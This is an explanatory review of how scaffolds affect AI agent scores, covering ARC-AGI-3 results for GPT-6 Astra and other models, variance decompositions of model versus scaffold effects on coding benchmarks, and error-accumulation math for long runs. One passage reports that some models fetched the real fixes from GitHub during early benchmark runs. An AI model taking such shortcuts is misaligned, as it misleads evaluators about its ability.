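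ARC Prize took these as failures of the models, but OpenAI suspected the scaffold. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In replays, the model thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of this to the discarded reasoning and the rolling truncation. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's average human tester would score 48%, since the baseline comes from people who completed each level.

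OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings, and ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on 55 "semi-private" games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. ARC Prize doesn't publish these games but does send them to the companies whose models it tests.

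| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

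With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With no reasoning effort, it beat its best result in the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little.

Runs with the adapter also cost 34% to 60% less, depending on the setting. With the adapter, runs at higher reasoning levels cost less than runs at lower ones, probably because the model needed fewer turns. ARC Prize found that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both scaffolds. This comparison leaves out every game that Astra solved only with the adapter, so it doesn't measure the savings on the hardest games. Even the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted,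 before bonuses.

The row with no reasoning effort suggests that hidden reasoning was not the main thing the adapter preserved. The adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points at that setting. If the setting really switches hidden reasoning off, there was almost none to retain, and most of the gain would have come from compaction or another difference in how the adapter handles the history. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published a test of each feature alone.

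Many reports described Astra's result as a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, but the first figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness and the second is for Astra in the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, printed the two figures side by side and explained the changed settings in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the scores are 7.8% and 62.7% when both models use the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake.

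TNW's headline, by contrast, gives the scaffold too much credit. In the same Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for Sol, on the public games, and 37 for Astra, which couldn't have gained more because it had reached the top of the scale. With both settings, Sol still reached only 38.3%, so the 99.9% score also required a much better model.

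By December, the leading models had nearly the same adapter scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

### Scaffolds written for the games

Other developers gave the models far more help than ARC Prize did, and some of it was specific to the test. Strands Agents makes an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents describes the scaffold as the same minimal one its customers use in ordinary products.

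The code around the basic loop is different, though the loop itself may be the same. A program turns each board into text and adds it to a log of the whole game. The model searches the log with Python and other tools, then writes its next moves into a file for the program to carry out. The published code takes its tools from PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues developed for long tasks of this kind and tested on ARC-AGI-3. PRO-LONG's prompt for these games includes hints that the Standard harness leaves out: a rise in the score means the model has cleared a level, most games have a limit on steps, and patches of one colour may be the player, walls or goals. The prompt also instructs the model to use as few actions as possible, which the benchmark rewards. If Strands Agents kept that prompt as well as the tools, Opus 5 started with all of this advice.

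The two Opus 5 scores also seem to come from different games. Strands Agents ran 25 games, the size of the public set, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private games. ARC Prize called the public games easier in its launch paper but calls them harder in its current testing policy, so the 70-point difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

None of this gave Opus 5 the rules of any game, so it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games to work them out. Fox and colleagues' experiments show more clearly how much the log itself contributes, because their comparison agent had the same hints, tools and limit of 500 actions, but no log. GPT-5.5, running inside Codex on the public games, averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it.

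Fox and colleagues then varied what the agent could do with the log. When it could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, then adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and then adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%. A complete record therefore helped little until the model could search it with code. A smaller context window did no harm as long as the log was available. When they made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, within normal variation between runs, while the agent without it got worse.

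Keeping a full log also helps outside ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues had the same agent play five attempts in a row from the same starting point in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. The log gave GPT-5.6 only a modest advantage in the first attempt. Its best score across all five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, on a scale based on how often human players who got that far went on to win.

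Some scaffolds push the model towards a particular method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the agent write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Their scaffold replayed any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raises the total, but not by enough to explain the gain. The official score therefore greatly understated what the model could do on these games.

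ARC Prize objects that such scaffolds can contain their designers' intelligence. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested those scaffolds on the others. One scaffold, built by Fox and colleagues at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with specially built scaffolds doesn't carry over to new games. The later results weaken that conclusion, since adding the same kind of log raised the average score on the public games and helped in NetHack. But the scaffolds' designers had access to those public games, so tests on games they had never seen would be more convincing.

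One such test used a cheaper system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on an open-weight Qwen model and running on a single graphics processor without internet access. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain when the context window is replaced. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition leaderboard, which used hidden games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, not only the files.

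### Playing the game and keeping notes

The ability to work out the games was Astra's own, since neither of ARC Prize's scaffolds contained any game's rules, and the adapter returned only boards the model had already seen and text based on its earlier work. The adapter also made the test more like the one people took, because human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. If a company wants to know whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar system, the score with the adapter is the better guide, because the company can use the same settings.

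The Standard harness also tests how well a model keeps its own notes. It shows the model every board and tells it that its reply will carry over, so a model that wrote down each rule as it discovered it would need much less help from the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored within three points of each other with their adapters but 20 points apart in the Standard harness. Since both could solve nearly all the games, the 20-point gap probably reflects how well each kept its own notes.

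Training may explain part of this difference. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning retained, so they have had little need to learn to copy conclusions into their replies. Astra's scores in the Standard column fit this explanation, with 35.2% at no reasoning effort but only 17.5% at low effort. Without private reasoning, any thinking the model writes goes into its reply, where the next turn can use it. With low effort, some of the thinking happens in private and is lost before the next turn. ARC Prize doesn't explain the two scores, and each comes from a single run, so this is only a guess. An experimenter could test it by telling Astra to write every conclusion into its reply and seeing whether its score rises.

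ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and leaves each one to decide what to preserve. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it used only its own minimal scaffold for official scores, but it predicted that the best general ideas from outside scaffolds would end up in developers' own products. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that prediction, and OpenAI says that neither setting specifically targets ARC-AGI-3.

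The adapter does make the agent's work harder to check, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning it preserves. ARC Prize can read the notes that Astra writes in its replies, though many are in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. An outsider can compare such a plan with the moves that follow.

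Developers have options besides hidden memory and a short set of notes. For Astra, OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex that keeps notes from one context window to the next and lets the model search the earlier windows. OpenAI's reason is that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed.

### What ARC Prize concluded about Astra

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to solve games eventually but to need far more exploration than people.

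ARC Prize also ran Astra inside PRO-LONG, which supplied only the means to write and run code. Astra chose which tools to build for each game, including programs to read the board, search for routes and plan moves. In a maze game with guards, it began with `maze_solver.py`, added `combat_solver.py` for the fighting rules and `patrol_solver.py` for guards that move, and used `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against the actual board. The human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

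ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does. Astra matched people's efficiency on these games, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, whereas much of what people learn to do is more open-ended. ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

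## How much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold

One model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in two different scaffolds, but few tests depend as heavily on memory as those games do. Studies of software tasks disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when three models tried to fix the same bugs, scores varied nearly eight times as much between scaffolds as between models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used tasks from the same test, SWE-bench Verified, and found that changing the scaffold altered about as many results as running the same agent again. Both can be right, because the scaffold's effect depends on which models and scaffolds a researcher compares.

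### Splitting a score into four parts

Suppose several models each run several times in each of several scaffolds. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of every run as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all scaffolds is above or below the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average across all models. Adding both effects to the overall average gives the predicted score for a model and scaffold pair. The interaction is the pair's actual average minus that prediction, so it is positive when a scaffold suits a model unusually well. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average.

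A variance decomposition measures how much each part matters by squaring it, averaging the squares over all the runs, and dividing by the total variance.

Suppose model A averages 70% in scaffold X and 74% in scaffold Y, while model B averages 40% and 48%. Each pair runs twice, scoring two points above its average once and two points below it once. The overall average is 58. Model A averages 72 and model B averages 44, so their effects are +14 and −14. Scaffold X averages 55 and scaffold Y averages 61, so their effects are −3 and +3. The predicted score for A in X is 58 + 14 − 3 = 69, and the remaining point in its average of 70 is the interaction. The squared effects average 196 for the model, 9 for the scaffold and 1 for the interaction. Adding 4 for noise gives a total variance of 210, of which the model accounts for 93% and the scaffold for 4%.

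The next two rows of the table each change one thing in this comparison. One uses model C, which is nearly as good as A, and the other uses Z, a poor scaffold.

| Models | Scaffolds | Scores in the first scaffold | Scores in the second scaffold | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X and Y | 70, 40 | 74, 48 | 93% | 4% | 0.5% | 2% |
| A and C | X and Y | 70, 66 | 74, 74 | 7% | 60% | 7% | 27% |
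| A and B | Z and Y | 46, 16 | 74, 48 | 46% | 53% | 0.2% | 1% |

Scaffolds X and Y differ by six points in both of the first two rows, but the scaffold's share rises from 4% to 60% because the two models' scores are closer together in the second row. In the last row, models A and B differ by 28 points, as they do in the first, but their share is half as large because one scaffold is much worse than the other.

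Zhang and colleagues summarise their results with a ratio. They divide the average variation in a model's score across scaffolds by the average variation in scores across models within a scaffold. The ratio is 0.05 for models A and B in scaffolds X and Y, and 5 for models A and C in the same scaffolds. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when scaffold effects vary more than model effects, because the interaction between model and scaffold adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator.

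If each pair runs only once, nobody can separate the interaction from noise. Many published comparisons have this limit.

### Evidence for a large effect

Zhang and colleagues' Binding Constraint Thesis holds that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, scores often vary at least as much across scaffolds as across models. They would consider it refuted if an experiment varied both and found that the models mattered more.

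Zhang and colleagues draw their argument from control engineering. A model has to work from what the scaffold puts in its context window, and it can't tell that its last step failed unless the scaffold shows it. On this view the scaffold is the controller and the model is a component that it steers. If a command fails at step 10 and the scaffold reports the failure at step 14, the model has built four steps on the false assumption that the command worked. Zhang and colleagues grant that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but they hold that recovering from mistakes is the scaffold's job.

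That last inference is too strong. A model with a command line can run the tests, read the failures and undo its edits itself, and models differ widely in whether they do so.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models twice in each of three scaffolds, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full 500. The models had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). The minimal scaffold kept the whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried failures. The full one also made the model check each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

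| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised the score by 8.5 to 13 points. Changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points. The ratio of the two variances was 7.8. For these runs, the four-part formula attributes 87% of the variance to the scaffold, 9% to the interaction, 3% to the model and 1% to noise.

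Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 holds everywhere. They chose similar models and dissimilar scaffolds, and both choices push the figure up. They also report that two models swapped places when the scaffold changed in six of nine possible cases. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one extra task solved in one of the two runs. The two runs of each pair never differed by more than one task in a hundred, which is much less variation than coding agents usually show.

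Larger gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which often runs the same model in more than one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's own generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's gap was nearly 48 points. The short version has only 50 tasks, so chance could easily produce a 10-point difference, but 34 points is far more than chance would ordinarily produce.

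SWE-agent was designed for fixing software, while the generalist scaffold also has to handle web browsing, customer service and scientific questions, and requires the model to take every action by writing Python. Sonnet's gap is good evidence that an unsuitable scaffold can halve a score, but it doesn't show how much scores would differ between two suitable ones.

*Just a Wrapper?*, an MIT analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, used the same leaderboard to compare how well the model and the scaffold each explain scores, across 18 models and eight benchmarks. The benchmark and the price of the run together explained 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold to these two predictors improved the prediction of scores more than adding the identity of the model. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order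 when the scaffold changed.

This method holds price fixed, so it measures a scaffold's performance for the money. A scaffold that solves the same tasks with ten times the tokens counts as worse. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each, often the one they were written for, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that these scaffolds may be fitted too closely to it.

When price is left out, it is less clear whether models or scaffolds matter more. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts from the leaderboard by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. They found it about equally likely that models or scaffolds varied more in overall ability. They also found it likely (84%) that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they helped with, so an agent with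 a new scaffold may solve different problems without solving more.

The study also estimated how well a ranking would hold up if the tasks or scaffolds changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the benchmark, rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994, and rankings of the models inside them scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so even unlimited extra tasks would raise the scores for model rankings by at most 0.10.

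Liu and Han also cite two coding tests with large differences between scaffolds. In Harness-Bench, six scaffolds running the same pool of models differed by 23.8 points. In Claw-SWE-bench, five scaffolds running one model differed by 27.4 points. One scaffold in the second test scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark's software and 73.4% with a complete one, so such comparisons partly measure how carefully each scaffold was connected.

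### Evidence for a small effect

Several of the experiments that find little difference use mini-SWE-agent as their plain scaffold. It gives the model one tool, the command line. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) notes that each command runs in a fresh shell, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next. The scaffold's instructions and tool description take up about 800 tokens, against 16,600 for Claude Code. It does not compact the history, and a run stops when the history outgrows the context window.

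Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode. OpenCode is an open-source agent that, like Claude Code, has separate tools for searching and editing files and compacts its history. They cut off internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Then they reran every model without changing anything, most of them in all three scaffolds.

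On the 45 hardest tasks, which take a person an hour or more, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds had the same median effect, while switching models changed the outcome of 26%. Agents with the same model in different scaffolds also overlapped in the files they edited nearly as much as two runs of one agent did. Each of the three scaffolds came first for two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied for first on the remaining model.

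Those 45 tasks are too few to settle much about any one model, since a true difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The other 447 tasks give a more precise estimate for the four models that ran on them. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.9 to +1.2. For single models, the comparison could have missed differences under about 5 points.

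One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Replies also hit the limit in 52 attempts in Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks (two runs each), but less than 2 points better on the larger set.

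In *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, journalist Dickson (2026) reports a similar result from Berkeley's HarnessTax study. The study ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a four-tool scaffold called Pi, three times each on 60 tasks, and pass rates differed by only a few points between scaffolds.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no advantage to running a model in its developer's own scaffold rather than in Deep Agents, a generic one. It used 80 tasks, each run twice. Some came from private company codebases, and the rest were programming-contest problems published after the models' documented training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in Deep Agents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in Deep Agents. The 95% intervals for the difference (developer's scaffold minus Deep Agents) run from −10.0 to +7.5 points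 for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the experiment can't exclude an advantage of several points.

The near-zero average for Opus combines two opposite results. In the native scaffold, it scored 9 points lower on the 61 codebase tasks and 24 points higher on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split after seeing the data and presents it as a hypothesis for a new experiment to test. The task pool is also unusual in that 24 of the 80 tasks were included because the two native agents had disagreed on them in an earlier round.

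*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 642 tasks, after engineers had repaired or removed most of the faulty tasks in the original benchmark. Three open-weight models each made one counted attempt at every task in each of three scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
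| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models had almost no room to improve, so a better scaffold could hardly have raised their scores. Inkling had more room, and its scores spanned 7.5 points.

Richer scaffolds didn't do better on harder work either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses 58 chains of 20 requests, in which each request starts from the code left by the previous one. Four models ran the chains in mini-SWE-agent and in three scaffolds with more tools. No model completed more chains in any of the three than in mini-SWE-agent. In seven of the twelve comparisons the difference could be zero, and in the other five the richer scaffold was worse, by as much as 29 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex.

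Leaderboards can also support a small effect, if one looks only at the part where the comparison is possible. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied item response theory, which testing organisations use to separate the ability of exam candidates from the difficulty of questions. Here the agents are the candidates:

log-odds that an agent solves a task = model ability + scaffold ability + pair effect − task difficulty

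Across 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each on 500 tasks, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular combination of the two for 9%. Bulut distrusts that result because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model has run only in its own company's scaffold, and that scaffold has run no other model, no calculation can separate their contributions to the score.

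Bulut therefore kept only runs whose model appeared in at least two scaffolds and whose scaffold ran at least two models. That left 35 runs, covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The shares became 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for their pairing. The intervals are wide, 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives more precise estimates because far more of its models had run in several scaffolds, usually with five attempts at each task. On its 143 runs, the shares were 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold (with an interval of 4% to 14%) and 4% for their pairing.

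Predictions of new results also show how little the scaffold added. Bulut's method predicted the scores of 36 SWE-bench Verified runs, each combining a model and a scaffold that it had seen separately but never together. Its predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average of the same model's other runs, and ignoring the scaffold, was off by 7.2.

### Why the measurements disagree

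The table compares the studies that allow a decomposition. Bulut's pair effect includes noise. The shares for Dan and colleagues are rescaled because they decomposed the variance in single attempts at single tasks, 97% of which came from differences between tasks and from luck. Of the remainder, the model accounted for 2.65 percentage points, the scaffold for 0.29 and the interaction for 0.36.

| Study | What it compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Noise |
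|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 similar models, minimal to full scaffolds, coding | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 5 released scaffolds, medical work | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 10 models, 10 scaffolds, coding | 81% | 14% | 5% | in the pair effect |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 models, 45 scaffolds, command line | 88% | 8% | 4% | in the pair effect |
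| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 released scaffolds, coding | 80% | 9% | 11% | left out |

The quality of the weakest scaffold explains much of the spread. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all finished products that many people have tested. By comparison, even the full scaffold in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues looks weak. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of tasks in that scaffold, on a set of 100. In mini-SWE-agent, the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B solved about 76% of the 490 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Liu and Han could score, which were of similar difficulty. The models and tasks differ, but one would not expect mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line program with one tool, to score higher.

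One likely reason is the 50-step limit that Zhang and colleagues set. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 141 steps on the hardest tasks. A scaffold that avoids wasting steps helps a lot under such a limit, and in the logs from the minimal scaffold, the agent often makes a plausible fix and then runs out of steps.

The choice of models matters just as much, as in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues picked three that were nearly tied. Bulut's SWE-bench Verified runs date from 2023 to 2026 and range from 0.4% to 79.2% solved, so differences between models were bound to account for most of the variance. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, for 8,025 attempts in all. On the tasks that required finding a fact in a long patient history, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance was 0.64 for all five models. When they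 left out two of the models, it rose to 1.45 with the same scaffolds.

Their results also suggest that scaffolds matter more outside coding. Averaged over four kinds of medical work, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and for 40% in the patient histories. Much of this came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. One scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. Running out of time lowers scores less on coding tests, because the grade depends on whatever the agent has left in the files. In Arjmandi's experiment, 22 of the 81 graded attempts that hit the time limit had already produced a working fix.

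The medical results may not hold for every task outside coding. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On the data-analysis tasks, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

Single runs exaggerate scaffold effects because chance variation can be mistaken for a difference between scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of one agent on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In their own second run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode on the larger set, a statistically significant difference. In the first run, all three scaffolds had scored within 0.2 points of each other.

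A scaffold whose average effect is close to zero can still perform much worse with a particular model. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a coding test with layered constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, another open-source agent, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. These comparisons come without significance tests, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer who has chosen a model should therefore test it in the scaffold they plan to use.

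### Marcus's explanation of Claude Code

Marcus attributed Claude Code's advantage to its conventional code rather than to scaling the model. Liu and Han tested this by running the same Claude model in Claude Code and in other scaffolds, one of them much simpler. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Changing the model made a far larger difference, as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved only 10 or 11 of the tasks in Claude Code.

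On 391 of the easier tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The 2-point difference has a 90% interval of about 0 to 4 points and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It may still be real, in which case using Claude Code instead of mini-SWE-agent would reduce the failure rate from about 7% to 5%. That would be useful, but it is a small part of the agent's ability to fix software.

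Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its normal result on the 45 hardest tasks. The test could have missed a moderate effect, but it should have shown a large one.

Some evidence suggests that the scaffold does affect the score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to a public leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues cite. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. They suggest that Anthropic may train its models and its scaffold to fit each other. If so, the advantage would come partly from training, and Claude Code would help another company's model less.

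The claim that symbolic machinery explains Claude Code's success at bug fixing is probably wrong for recent Claude models, since mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with almost none of that machinery, does nearly as well. This is much weaker evidence against Marcus's broader view of neurosymbolic AI, because the model in mini-SWE-agent still runs compilers, search programs and tests through its one tool, a command line. Under Chollet's definition, that is enough to make the agent neurosymbolic.

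## Reliability over long and repeated runs, and recovery from errors

Much of the extra code in large scaffolds handles safety and error recovery, which may explain why it adds little to average scores on bug-fixing tasks. But someone who gives an agent a long job needs to know whether that run will succeed, and a company that starts thousands of runs needs to know how many will fail and whether anyone will notice the failures.

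### How errors add up over a run

If each step of a run succeeds with probability p and a single failed step ruins the run, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.95, a run of 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time and a run of 100 steps only 0.6%.

Now suppose the scaffold checks each step, detects a share d of the failures and repairs a share r of those it detects. Each step then succeeds with probability

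p + (1 − p)dr

If d is 0.8 and r is 0.9, the scaffold repairs 72% of failures. This raises the success rate of each step from 95% to 98.6%, and that of the 20-step run from about 36% to about 75%. The chance of success falls below one half after 14 steps without checks and after 50 steps with them. A model that failed on only 1.4% of steps would do equally well without checks, so we can't tell from the success rate of long runs whether the reliability comes from the model or the scaffold.

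The formula treats errors as independent, but an agent that misreads a specification at step 2 may build on that mistake until step 20. The formula also ignores false alarms. Suppose the check rejects 10% of correct steps, and redoing a correct step introduces an error 20% of the time. Each step then succeeds 96.7% of the time and the whole run 51% of the time, which removes more than half of the gain from checking. Finally, the formula assumes that errors can be repaired. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so only a check beforehand helps.

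In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran each task three times. The models solved 76.3% of the shortest tasks and 52.1% of the longest.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but in their own figures eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. They make this prediction by treating a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so it was predicted to solve 33% of the long ones (0.758⁴), but it solved only 22.2%. DeepSeek V3 was predicted to solve 74% and solved 84.8%.

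The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, but scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

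Khanal and colleagues also tried a scaffold that let the model save notes and put them back into the prompt on every turn. It didn't improve the long-task scores of any of the ten models. These notes used up part of a fixed token budget, whereas the game log that helped GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 stayed outside the context window until the model searched it with code. That may explain why the log helped and the notes didn't.

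### Whether repeated runs agree

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. It succeeds three times in a row 42% of the time (0.75³), but at least once in three attempts 98% of the time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose customers each get a single attempt.

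Multiplying success rates like this works for repeated attempts at one task, but not for an average over many tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in which GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 2% of them all eight times (0.61⁸), so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

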